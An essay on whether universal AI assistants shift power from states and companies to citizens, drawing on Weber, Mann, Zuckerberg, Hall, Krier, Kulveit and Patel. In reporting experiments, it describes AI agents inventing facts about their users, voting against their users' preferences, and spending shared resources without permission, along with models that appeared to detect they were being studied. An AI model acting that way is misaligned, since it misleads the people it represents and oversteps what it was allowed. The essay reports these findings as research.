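# Citizens' access to AI and the control of force, money and infrastructure

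## What the dispute is about, and what counts as power

People who study AI governance (how societies should direct and limit artificial intelligence) disagree about whether wide access to capable AI would give ordinary citizens more power over governments and large companies. Some expect that a personal AI assistant, which advises or acts for one individual, will let people deal on equal terms with institutions that used to have more expertise than they did. Others answer that institutions get their way through armed force, wealth and control of infrastructure (material power, for short), and that good advice doesn't give citizens any of these. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what the word "power" means.

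Suppose a company that owns four thousand flats has ignored a tenant's leaking ceiling for months and now wants twelve per cent more rent. Without help, the tenant feels vaguely wronged and can't afford a lawyer. With a capable AI assistant, the tenant can find out what the lease and the housing code require, compare the new rent with rents nearby, write a letter that a housing lawyer would sign, and fill in the court forms if the letter fails. This is cognitive assistance, meaning help with knowing, planning, writing, negotiating and deciding, rather than money, goods or force. It is probably worth most to people who could never afford it before.

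The company gets an assistant too, and uses it to answer every tenant's letter within minutes. The company still owns the building and can leave the flat empty for a year, while the tenant may have only six weeks of savings. If a court orders the tenant out, officers will come to enforce the order, and nothing the tenant's assistant writes that morning will stop them.

The courts and the police can also act for the tenant. A judge who finds for the tenant can order the repair, and the same officers can enforce it, so a good argument sometimes directs force that the person arguing doesn't own. How often this happens depends on the housing law, how long the court's queue is and whether the tenant can hold out until the hearing. Assistants might also help a thousand of the company's tenants withhold rent together, which would threaten its income in a way that a single letter doesn't. Both are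 cases of conversion, which means turning cognitive assistance into income, organisation, legal results or material power.

### Power to act and power over others

Philosophers distinguish the power to do something from power over someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* traces the "power to" sense to Thomas Hobbes, for whom power was a person's present means of obtaining some future good, and to Hannah Arendt, who meant people's ability to act together. Michel Foucault held that talk of power makes sense only if some people exercise it over others.

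The tenant who can now prepare a court filing has certainly gained power to do something. Power over the landlord is another matter. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, a four-volume history of the subject, defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and by that test the tenant has gained some only if the company becomes more likely to mend the ceiling. (The word "capacity" matters here. A landlord's ability to evict shapes how tenants behave even in years when it evicts nobody.)

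Mann distinguishes distributive power, which some people exercise over others, from collective power, which people gain by cooperating. Most relationships contain both. For example, workers and employers fight over wages but need each other to produce anything. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010, and the average lifespan doubled. These gains did not determine who could command whom. AI could likewise bring everyone cures, tutoring and cheap legal advice while leaving distributive power about as unequal as before, or more so. People who emphasize the cures may therefore be right, as may those who emphasize the inequality.

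Mann uses the term "diffused power" for power that nobody commands. His main example is markets, which constrain people without anyone giving an order, to the point where the constraint feels natural. The tenant's assistant can answer a demand from the landlord, but it has nobody to write to about the general level of rents in the city.

### Force, and the other sources of power

Force, in this dispute, means the ability to physically injure, confine or remove people against their will. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits, which is why a landlord who wants a tenant out generally needs a court order. Weber called force the means specific to the state, but not its normal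 or only means. *Politics as a Vocation* also defines politics as striving to share power or to influence its distribution, so a tenants' union that lobbies for a stricter repair law is engaged in politics even though it uses no force.

Weber also argued that, to stay in charge, a ruler needs material resources, such as weapons, buildings and funds, and a staff that obeys. Nobles and officials once owned these resources personally, but the modern state took them over, and a police officer now carries the state's gun much as a factory worker uses the company's machine. Staff members obey partly because they think the ruler is legitimate and partly for pay and honour, and Weber thought the fear of losing those rewards ultimately bound them to the ruler. A citizen with an AI assistant owns none of the state's weapons, but rulers have so far needed people to carry them.

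Weber observed in his lecture that power inside a political party goes to those who handle the work continuously, or to those on whom the organisation depends for money or personal support. An AI assistant that keeps the membership lists and drafts the minutes could help ordinary members with the continuous work, but it doesn't give them the money.

Mann's scheme is wider than Weber's, with four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and shared norms, and churches and mass movements have wielded it. Economic power comes from control over how people extract, make, distribute and consume things. Political power is the central regulation of life within a territory, through laws, courts and ministries, and only states have it. Mann (1986), in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, defined military power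 as physical force organised as "concentrated coercion". In a preface to the 2012 edition he changed this to concentrated lethal violence, because "coercion" could also cover a boss's threat to dismiss a worker.

The change separates military from political power, which Weber's definition combines. Mann points out that most states seldom start by killing. Police try riot tactics first, mixed units follow with tear gas and rubber bullets, and the army comes last. Many armed groups have never belonged to a state, and Mann claims that state armies have only rarely defeated guerrillas since the Second World War. If that is even roughly right, the side with more guns and money does not always win, and anyone who thinks material power alone decides conflicts has to explain why.

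The sociologist G. William Domhoff, summarising Mann in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, likens power to energy in physics, because any form can turn into any other and none is the basic one. Economic power can become political power, and religious power can raise an army. But in Mann's account each source has "relative" autonomy from the rest, so the conversion is imperfect. A billionaire can finance a candidate who then loses, and a police chief cannot easily use the post to get rich, at least not legally. Domhoff also notes that people without property have usually found it very hard to organise, and that open class conflict was therefore absent for much of Western history. Ralph Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann, concludes more generally that power always needs an organisation to contain it, so an idea has no effect unless a network or organisation carries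 it.

Cognitive assistance doesn't fit neatly under any of the four headings. It looks more like an input to all of them, and the closest parallel in Mann is his treatment of science. Schroeder had proposed science as a major autonomous structure of modern society, alongside markets and the state. Mann disagrees, arguing that science has enormously increased what humans can do collectively but has "very little distributive power", because scientists serve people who hold other kinds of power. For example, the physicists who made nuclear weapons possible did not end up in command of them.

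This is a good argument for the sceptics, but the parallel with science is weak in one important respect. Part of Mann's case is that science is based in elite professions and research institutions with almost no capacity to mobilise a social movement, whereas a personal assistant is on the phones of people who might join one. Like science, the assistant serves whoever directs it, but it is unclear how much someone with few other resources can do with it.

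### Gains, ownership and obedience

A person can become better off in absolute terms and still fall behind others. A relative gain is an improvement in one's position compared with someone else's. In a crude model of a court case between a tenant and a landlord, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total skilled effort. If the tenant puts in one unit and the landlord four, the tenant wins 20% of the time. If AI doubles both efforts, the tenant's chance stays at 20%. If AI triples the tenant's effort and quintuples the landlord's, the tenant makes a stronger case than before but wins only 13% of the time.

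In many real disputes, though, skill beyond a certain threshold adds little. If the housing code plainly requires a dry ceiling, the tenant needs only enough skill to cite the clause and prove the leak, and the landlord gains almost nothing from a hundredth hour of analysis. So it matters a great deal which conflicts have such a threshold and which are closer to an arms race.

The AI that writes the tenant's letter could also cut the wage that pays the tenant's rent. Labour is the work people do for pay. Capital is productive assets such as factories, data centres and software, and the money that can buy them. In Mann's description of capitalism, a few people own most economic resources and most workers command only their own skills. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, predicts that automation will by default send less money to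 workers and more to owners of capital. Workers also have bargaining power because they can refuse to do work that others need, and the tenant could lose that power if AI can do the work instead. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues on what they call gradual disempowerment, argues that AI undermines human influence over economies, cultures and states as it replaces human labour and thought.

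Most people also rent the assistant itself from a provider, the company that runs the model and gives users access to it. The provider sets the price and the rules and can change either. People can instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No provider can switch off a downloaded copy, but the user has to pay for the machine, and a cheap machine limits what the model can do.

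All of this assumes obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the person or body in charge of it asks. Whether engineers can build such systems is a separate and serious question. The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for recasting AI safety as a matter of who holds power when the more basic worry is whether anyone can control the systems. But even if engineers completely solved the control problem, the dispute about citizens' power would remain. The tenant and the company would each have a faithful assistant, and ownership of the building would not change. Perfect obedience might even favour those at the top, because an obedient machine would follow an order to fire on a crowd that a soldier could refuse. Assuming obedience also leaves some doubt about whether the user who gives a rented assistant its instructions or the provider who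 sets its limits is "in charge" of it.

### The sceptical argument

The case against expecting much from citizens' access to AI comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Power over people rests, in the end, on material means: armed force, wealth and control of infrastructure.
2. Cognitive assistance does not readily convert into those means.
3. The states and companies that already hold those means get AI as well.
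4. So citizens gain little leverage over them, even if AI makes citizens' lives better in other respects.

*Anthropic and Alignment*, an article in the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, makes the bluntest version of the claim about material means. It argues that relations between countries depend on the ability to "project force and coerce others", not on lawyers or judges. The claim is weaker inside a country with working courts, because judges there do direct the use of force. It also leaves out ideological power, which Mann treats as a separate source of power.

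The claim about conversion is separate from the claim about rivals' access. Even if citizens could easily convert access to AI into power, they could still fall behind institutions that convert it faster. If conversion is hard, it may be hard for everyone, though a company that already owns the building needs it less.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that those who hold material power can do without citizens' cooperation. As long as governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, people have leverage because they can refuse to cooperate, and AI assistants might help them refuse together. Without that dependence, the conclusion would be much harder to reject.

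80,000 Hours comes closest to accepting the argument. It expects AI to give the most power to those with capital and the best systems, though it also lists ways in which power might stay dispersed. Zuckerberg rejects the argument in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), which says that people with superintelligent assistants will check businesses and governments. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) similarly argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit amends the argument in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). He thinks personal assistants help at the margin, but that citizens also need something like a state that is itself committed to empowering them.

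## The case that AI for everyone shifts power to citizens

People who expect AI to strengthen citizens are mostly talking about countries where courts, elections and markets still work. They rarely claim that good advice can defeat an army. They argue that if everyone has a capable assistant, nobody can gain an advantage by being the only side with expertise. Voters can keep track of what officials do between elections. Large groups in which each person has only a little at stake can act together, which used to take more effort than it was worth to them. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

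### A superintelligent lawyer on both sides

In Meta's essay, Mark Zuckerberg argues that people want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have to favour some people's values over others', even if its makers meant well. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and institutions with competing interests check one another. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

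Zuckerberg supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money.

The crude model of a court case, in which the tenant began with a 20% chance of winning, shows what this requires. The tenant has one unit of skill and the landlord has four. Suppose that AI adds to these amounts instead of multiplying them, and that both sides get the same assistant, worth twenty units. The tenant now has 21 units against 24 and wins 47% of the time, because the landlord's three-unit lead is small relative to the total. This is probably the optimists' best argument, but it depends on the two assistants being roughly equal. If the landlord can buy five times as much AI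 effort, the tenant has 21 units against 104 and wins 17% of the time, which is less than the original 20%.

In cybersecurity, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system, but Zuckerberg argues that if everyone has that skill, people will find and fix the flaws and all systems will become safer than they are now. Unlike a legal argument, which the other side can answer with a better one, a repair holds against any level of skill because the flaw is gone. The danger is in the time between discovery and repair, because an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Zuckerberg seems to accept this, since he wants AI companies to help the government secure critical infrastructure in the near term.

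His last example is a business. If a single company had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, whereas a market in which every company had it would be more dynamic than today's. He expects people to start businesses without raising money or building large teams, and small groups to run companies at significant scale. That amounts to a claim that AI can stand in for capital as well as for expertise, which is plausible for a software product and much less so for a block of flats. He also expects plenty of jobs, because computing power will always be limited and people will do better to spend it on valuable inventions than on automating existing work. (Even if he is right, this doesn't settle what the jobs will pay.)

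Zuckerberg's examples all compare a monopoly on superintelligence with universal access. Most sceptics would agree that the monopoly is worse, but their doubts are about universal access itself.

### How much inequality the balance allows

Zuckerberg expects the state to keep an advantage over citizens. He writes that police and armed forces have more weapons than citizens and gather more intelligence about them. He expects them also to have more computing power, which will get them much better results from the same models, and in some cases better models. He considers this desirable because he thinks the people who stop criminals and terrorists should always have the advantage. He also wants AI companies to give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and engineers to help use them. Officials would therefore have the most powerful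 models before the public did.

Citizens wouldn't all have equally capable AI assistants. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through a continuous auction. Zuckerberg says this will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. But an auction also directs scarce computing power to whoever will pay the most, and in a dispute between a landlord and tenants, the landlord can usually pay more.

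The state's advantage makes sense if the government obeys the law and uses it against criminals. Zuckerberg recognises that governments can also become tyrannical, and his safeguards are wide access to AI, few restrictions on individuals, and a private mode in which even the provider can't read a user's conversations. That mode could be very useful to a journalist or an opposition organiser. But he doesn't explain how citizens would restrain a government that had the weapons, more computing power and sometimes better models, and no longer obeyed the courts.

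Zuckerberg himself raises another difficulty, which is AI that improves itself. He thinks that any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then produce more intelligence than everyone else's systems combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive while still letting people direct most of it. The balance of power would then depend on a few companies keeping that commitment when breaking it might be extremely profitable.

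### Voters who can keep up

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, focuses more on what citizens could do with AI inside democratic institutions. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from Free Systems, the research group he runs, he compares AI with printing. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet traced the Enlightenment and modern democracy to the printing press, which made copies of any work cheap. Hall argues that AI makes analysis cheap too. He acknowledges that Europe took roughly two centuries to work through the wars and propaganda that came with printing. He also notes that presses were fairly scattered, whereas a few companies run today's leading AI models and can alter them remotely.

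Hall divides the task into three layers. The information layer concerns what voters and officials know, and his best evidence here is about newspapers. James Snyder and David Strömberg found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted in a less partisan way, and legislators worked harder. Information did give voters some power over legislators, but presumably because voters could remove them.

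Current models do not always give voters good advice. Hall's group found that models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters in Japan, apparently because they had access to the party's website but little access to established newspapers. Someone who wanted to influence millions of assistants might therefore start by publishing a lot of free text.

The representation layer would give each person an AI political delegate. Few people have time to follow what their representatives do, so representatives can get away with serving special interests or being lazy. A delegate could follow every council and school board meeting, flag decisions that affect its user, file public comments and claim benefits the user has missed. For example, it might warn the tenant, in time to object, that the council was about to weaken the repair code.

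Hall has tested such delegates, and so far they work badly. In Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, he and his colleagues asked thirty Stanford students to vote on ten real shareholder proposals. A week later, each student trained an AI agent by talking to it about their views. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two agents matched all ten votes, one trained by a student who had demanded harder questions and the other by a student who had told it to argue back.

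The class then put the agents into a simulated legislature where they could buy and sell votes with tokens. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences. Others spent tokens bribing agents that already agreed with them. In an earlier simulation, Hall had asked agents to divide a limited budget and write their own constitution. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents were spending nearly all their debating time on procedure.

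These results are early indications at best. The students' agents ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger models might do much better. The sample was also tiny, with one class voting on ten proposals. Hall said in Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* that his group releases new research every week because AI companies change their products too quickly for researchers to rely on slower methods alone.

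A delegate that starts out faithful may also change. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall's group ran 3,680 sessions in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google summarised a technical document. In half the sessions, a simulated manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. The models then answered a political survey. After the repetitive work, their answers shifted about 2% to 5% along a seven-point scale towards questioning the legitimacy of the system. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference. When models wrote notes for later copies of themselves, the shift carried over to copies given easy work.

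The group treats this as role-play rather than conviction, and some models showed signs of detecting that they were in a study. The experiment also measured survey answers, not how an agent would vote for a user. A shift of a few per cent in a delegate's views would be a small problem, except that its user might never notice. Manipulation seems more serious, because in another of Hall's experiments small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal flipped an AI's voting recommendation, and in politics a user's opponents often write the proposal.

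Hall calls governance, the remaining layer, the hardest. Even faithful delegates would run on systems that private companies own, which matters most when a user wants to complain about the company itself. Companies have published principles for their models, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can change them at any time. Hall thinks companies will give up real power only under pressure from governments, competitors or the public, and that none of these pressures is strong enough now. He suggests something like a constitutional convention for AI, and conditional promises in which a company agrees that, if its rivals do the same, it will accept outside reviewers with the authority to halt its work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) likewise stressed in his newsletter, *Import AI 451*, that any benefit to society would take a lot of intentional work.

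### Ten thousand residents and a factory

Citizens who know what is happening still have to act together. Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could let them do this with almost no expense or effort. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding the people a deal would affect, agreeing on terms and making sure everyone keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict without a regulator.

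One of Krier's examples is a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Suppose the extra output would earn the factory $2 million a year, and each resident would need $300 a year to put up with the smoke. The total harm is $3 million a year, so the expansion would do more harm than good. The factory can act alone, but the residents would have to organise, and nobody organises them because that person would give up weeks of evenings to protect $300.

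If each resident had an agent that could put a dollar figure on how much its user minds smoke, the agents could find one another, add up the figures and quote the factory a single price of $3 million. The factory would lose money by expanding at that price, so it wouldn't expand. If the extra output were worth $5 million, the factory could pay the residents $4 million, or $400 each, and both sides would be better off. At a dollar per agent, organising all 10,000 residents would cost $10,000. Krier calls such a coalition a "digital union" that could counterbalance concentrated wealth.

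This assumes the residents have a legal right to clean air. If the factory instead has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it at least $2 million, or $200 each, to stop the expansion. In Coase's idealised world the factory does not expand in either case, but in the second the residents end up $2 million poorer. In practice, people with few savings may not have $200 to spare, and then the factory would expand. Krier accepts this point. He calls the choice of who starts with which right constitutional, and he would start from existing law and leave later changes to democratic politics. He also wants some community decisions to give each person an equal vote regardless of wealth.

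Easier communication doesn't remove every obstacle to a deal. If the residents have to pay, each would prefer to keep the $200 and let the others buy the clean air. Agents might solve this with conditional promises to pay only if nearly all the other residents do. If the factory has to pay, a resident can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a club whose members privately state the least they would accept. Software then makes one offer and pays everyone the same price. He thinks members would then have no reason to exaggerate. But if the price has to satisfy every member, the member with the highest demand sets it and can gain by asking for more. Krier's other remedy, a tax on the value that people claim, might work better.

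A reader of the essay objected that some transaction costs are useful because they reveal who really cares. AI has made customised job applications trivial to send, for example, so employers now learn less from them. The same could happen with letters to a council. Ten thousand letters used to mean that thousands of people had given up an evening, and officials might reasonably ignore ten thousand that took no effort to write.

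Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a test of personal agents that Krier's publisher helped to run in June 2026, in a month-long pop-up village in California. The organisers deployed 239 agents. A matching system found 9,688 possible connections between participants and showed people 572 of them, of which 147 led to a conversation. In successful matches, the agents typically negotiated for about five seconds, but the median time from discovery to both people saying yes was 20 hours. So real-world coalitions may form only as fast as people answer messages, which would still be very fast for a residents' association.

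The villagers' AI representatives also divided $10,000 of community money among proposals, but nobody asked the villagers to confirm the result. Some agents invented facts about their users, and together the agents used up the village's shared computing credits. The villagers were friendly and had chosen to attend an event about technology and other experiments, and they faced no opponent such as a factory.

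In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier called cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption" and said that he hadn't really thought about timelines. He expects people with an interest in the current system, such as planning authorities, to obstruct it. He accepts that users with better models may get better deals, as happened in Anthropic's Project Deal trial, though he expects the advantage to shrink as models improve. He suggests public vouchers for agents to help people who can't pay for them.

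### Bargaining with someone who can break the deal

The residents' price matters only if the factory has to respect it. Krier writes that a court must be able to make a company pay what its agent agreed to. Under his scheme, the state would plan less but would still need to define rights and enforce contracts.

When the other party is the state, bargaining can fail because people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. Krier discusses this problem, called the political Coase theorem problem, and credits it to the economist Daron Acemoglu. For example, a ruler might take $2 million a year in bribes at a port, costing traders $3 million. Both sides would gain if the traders paid the ruler $2.5 million to stop. But the ruler could take that money and still demand bribes, since no court could enforce the deal against him. If the ruler gave up the port first, the traders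 would have no reason to keep paying. The deal fails even if negotiating costs nothing, so better negotiating agents don't solve the problem.

Krier offers two countermeasures. One is transparency. If agents have publicly recorded what something is worth and who owns it, stealing it does a government more political damage. The other is to automate parts of government oversight, including auditing, monitoring public spending, settling disputes and detecting corruption.

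Both would help against a corrupt official whose superiors or voters want honest government. Transparency helps less when everyone already knows about the theft and nobody can punish it. An automated auditor also needs someone with the authority to keep it running and act on its findings, and a determined ruler would presumably try to appoint that person. So Krier's proposal works best where institutions already restrain the government. He calls the problem tricky and claims only to have countermeasures.

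### Decentralisation as a choice

The arguments of Zuckerberg, Hall and Krier all depend on many people having capable AI, but the technology may favour concentration. In the 1970s, hobbyists who wanted to take computing away from large institutions benefited from machines that were becoming smaller and cheaper. AI has mostly improved through scaling, which means using more computing power, data and electricity in ever larger data centres. In an essay for Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, writes that he expects scaling to keep making AI more intelligent, and worries that by default power could end up with the few parties that can afford such systems, or with the AI itself.

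But he doesn't think this settles who benefits, because people, institutions and legislators can decide how much efficiency to trade for individual autonomy. Although he works on AI safety himself, he is also suspicious of safety as a reason for central control. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but Barak thinks people later realised that the loss of freedom hadn't been worth it. He wants developers to distribute power from the start, because a centralised project that promises to share power later may end in a new dictatorship, as some revolutions have.

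This shows that a decentralised future is possible, but not how likely it is. Personal computers spread partly because they were cheap. If distributing AI widely is somewhat less efficient, as Barak suggests it may be, a country or company that does it anyway could lose ground to one that doesn't. Societies do sometimes accept such losses (many countries banned child labour although it was profitable), usually after long political fights in which the people who wanted the change already had some power.

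### Interests, and claims that need evidence

Several of these writers have ties to companies that sell AI. Meta's capital budget for 2026 is roughly $145 billion, mostly for data centres, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*, and Meta needs people to use what it builds. Fortune (2026) reported that the company has long favoured open models but has struggled to keep up with rivals that haven't taken that approach. Meta's enthusiasm for open models has also varied, and in its 2025 statement *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Axios pointed out that Meta can currently train its AI on nearly all of its users' conversations with it, although the company has recently added an incognito mode.

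Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment firm. Krier and Barak work for AI developers, and Barak wrote his essay after a discussion with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. None of this makes their arguments wrong. A product can be good for Meta and for the people who use it, and Hall published results that make AI delegates look unreliable. But it is a good reason to look for independent evidence on the factual claims that the case needs:

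- **AI narrows gaps in skill more than money widens them.** Results from courts and negotiations could show this, provided that researchers look at who wins and not just at how many people file claims.
- **People without capital can turn AI help into income.** New businesses would have to survive and pay their founders, including in industries where someone else owns the land or the machines.
- **Cheap coordination produces groups that can hold out.** Ten thousand agents can agree on a price in seconds, but a rent strike requires their users to risk eviction for months.
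- **Agents stay loyal.** They would have to represent their users accurately over long periods, resist manipulation by opponents and act against their own provider when asked.
- **Repairs spread faster than attacks.** Otherwise universal access to hacking skill would leave ordinary people less secure, at least for a while.
- **Providers keep most computing power under users' direction.** This would have to remain true even if self-improving AI or government contracts paid better.
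- **Those who hold force remain answerable to courts and voters.** Nearly every mechanism in the case depends on this, and AI itself might change it.

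## The case that force, money and infrastructure still decide

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would like AI to have a "symmetric property", so that citizens could use it to check their government as effectively as the government could use it to monitor and control them. In his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he concludes that it probably won't. He thinks AI lets everybody get more power from the assets and authority they already have. The government starts with a monopoly of violence, and AI will give it a workforce that never questions an order.

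Patel expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce in armies, governments and companies within twenty years, including soldiers and police. He argues that some forms of mass surveillance have so far been legal but impractical. American agencies can get, without a warrant, much of the data that people share with banks, phone companies and email providers. No agency has had the staff to read it all, but AI can. AI assistants can also help citizens use neglected assets, such as unclaimed benefits and public records that nobody checks, but these assets are worth much less than a police force in a direct conflict with the state.

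Zuckerberg and Barak see wide access as a safeguard, but Patel thinks it also makes mass surveillance easier for the government. He admires Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for this purpose, but doubts such refusals can work for long. He expects other developers to match today's best models within about a year, and the government can then run an open-weight model that is good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

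A month earlier, Patel had suggested a more hopeful idea. While interviewing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he said that if each AI served its own user, the present balance of power might survive, because everyone would have an AI advocating for them. This is close to his later view, because if AI multiplies everyone's assets by the same factor, the balance stays where it is, including its inequality. The balance gets worse if a shortage of staff had been limiting what governments did. Amodei hoped that personal AI could shield people in authoritarian countries from surveillance, but said he didn't know whether it would, and recalled that people once had similar hopes for social media.

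### States and companies get assistants too

Kulveit reaches a similar conclusion without starting from violence. He imagines, for illustration, that individuals have 60% of the world's agency (roughly, the capacity to pursue and achieve goals), companies 20% and states 20%. He then gives every individual a loyal AI and asks whether companies and states get one too. If they don't, individuals gain, but it would be strange for the organisations that pay for the data centres to go without. If they do, every citizen may get some minimum level of AI, but whoever spends more on computation will get a much more capable one.

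Suppose individuals have 60% of total capability, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI doubles what each individual can do and quadruples what companies and states can do, the 60, 20 and 20 become 120, 80 and 80. Individuals are twice as capable as before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 43%.

Kulveit thinks unequal access to AI would widen the advantage large companies already have over individuals, such as being able to hire better lawyers than a tenant can. At present both sides think with human brains, and in some disputes a company can't be cleverer than its cleverest employee on the case, whom an individual can sometimes outsmart. That limit disappears once companies buy their thinking as computation. Kulveit would expect a cheap assistant to lose to a top model running on as much computing power as the company cares to buy.

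He also thinks organisations have more to gain from the change than individuals do. A human brain runs one person quite well, but a company has to spread its thinking over thousands of brains and loses information and time in the process. Moving that thinking onto computers could remove much of the loss.

Kulveit is unsure about all this and says a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect outcomes would be useful. His research group tried to study bargaining between unequal AIs, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Other researchers have since run such experiments. Larger models earned more in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), and the stronger model earned more as both buyer and seller in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

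But a clever AI isn't necessarily a good bargainer. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told AI agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this well but didn't reliably get better deals from it. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored whether their side had good alternatives or time to spare, and tended to concede more when in the stronger position. So a landlord's AI may fail to take advantage of the landlord's ability to wait. I don't expect that to last, because paying customers notice this sort of mistake.

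Kulveit thinks companies would coordinate better than individuals even if they only had more AIs, not better ones. A company's AIs can share information and work towards one goal. The AIs of a thousand tenants serve a thousand people, some of whom want repairs while others mainly want low rent. Patel described an extreme version in an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*. A firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole successful team, as many times as its computing power allowed. Copies of the chief executive's AI could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, so the staff would do almost exactly what the top wanted. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

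One reader who replied to Kulveit objected that personal AIs whose users share values could also coordinate much better than human negotiators. This is Krier's hope for the residents near the factory. It seems reasonable for residents who all dislike smoke, but less so for people whose interests conflict. Another reader pointed out that the richest individuals would pull ahead even if companies and states had no AI, because many ways of making money work better for people who already have a lot of it.

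Even so, Kulveit thinks personal AIs help a little. He prefers a world with them to one where only companies and states have capable representatives. "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper he co-wrote, also recommends developing AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people.

### Why the centre may gain more

There is an economic reason to expect large organisations to benefit from AI. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge. A café manager, for example, knows things about the neighbourhood's tastes that head office doesn't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this limit on central control by turning local knowledge into data that head office can copy, and by letting head office process far more data than human managers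 could.

Their model has a headquarters and N similar local managers. Headquarters can keep track of K branches at once. Coordination with other branches multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working alone can realise a share α of the value that the same effort would have in partnership with headquarters. Central ownership produces more in total whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

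Take a chain with 100 branches and an α of 0.2. If headquarters can track only 20 branches, coordination has to make each manager's effort about six times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

A personal assistant would raise α, because it helps the manager do without headquarters. But even if α rose to 1, the factor needed would be only about 2, as long as headquarters could track every branch. In this example, then, AI at headquarters increases centralisation more than AI for the managers can reduce it.

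The model is about who should own branches, and citizens aren't branch managers, but the history of retailing fits it fairly well. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Ordinary information technology, rather than recent AI, drove much of that change. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite in the late 1980s, and central managers then decided what each store would stock.

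Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, such as those where the situation is too rare for a model to have learned it or the law requires a human to decide. They also argue that economic concentration affects politics, because large firms can lobby more effectively and firms whose AI selects and summarises the news become gatekeepers of public debate. They think the danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the central decision-makers to account.

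### Three ways the arithmetic can go

A toy model helps separate these claims. In it, a party's power equals its resources times an AI multiplier, and a citizen has 1 unit of resources while an institution has 100. The numbers are illustrative, and the last row replaces resources with skill.

| What AI does | Before | After | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies everyone's resources by 10 | 1 against 100 | 10 against 1,000 | stays at 100 | 99 to 990 |
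| Multiplies resources by (resources)^0.3 | 1 against 100 | 1 against about 398 | 100 to about 398 | 99 to about 397 |
| Raises skill up to a ceiling of 10, where only skill counts | 1 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 5 to 1 | 4 to 0 |

**Equal multipliers.** The simplest form of Patel's leverage argument assumes that everyone gets equally good AI and uses it equally well. Whether the citizen is worse off depends on whether the ratio of the two sides' resources or the gap between them decides the contest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the two kinds of contest in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), with lawsuits, strikes, elections and wars among his examples.

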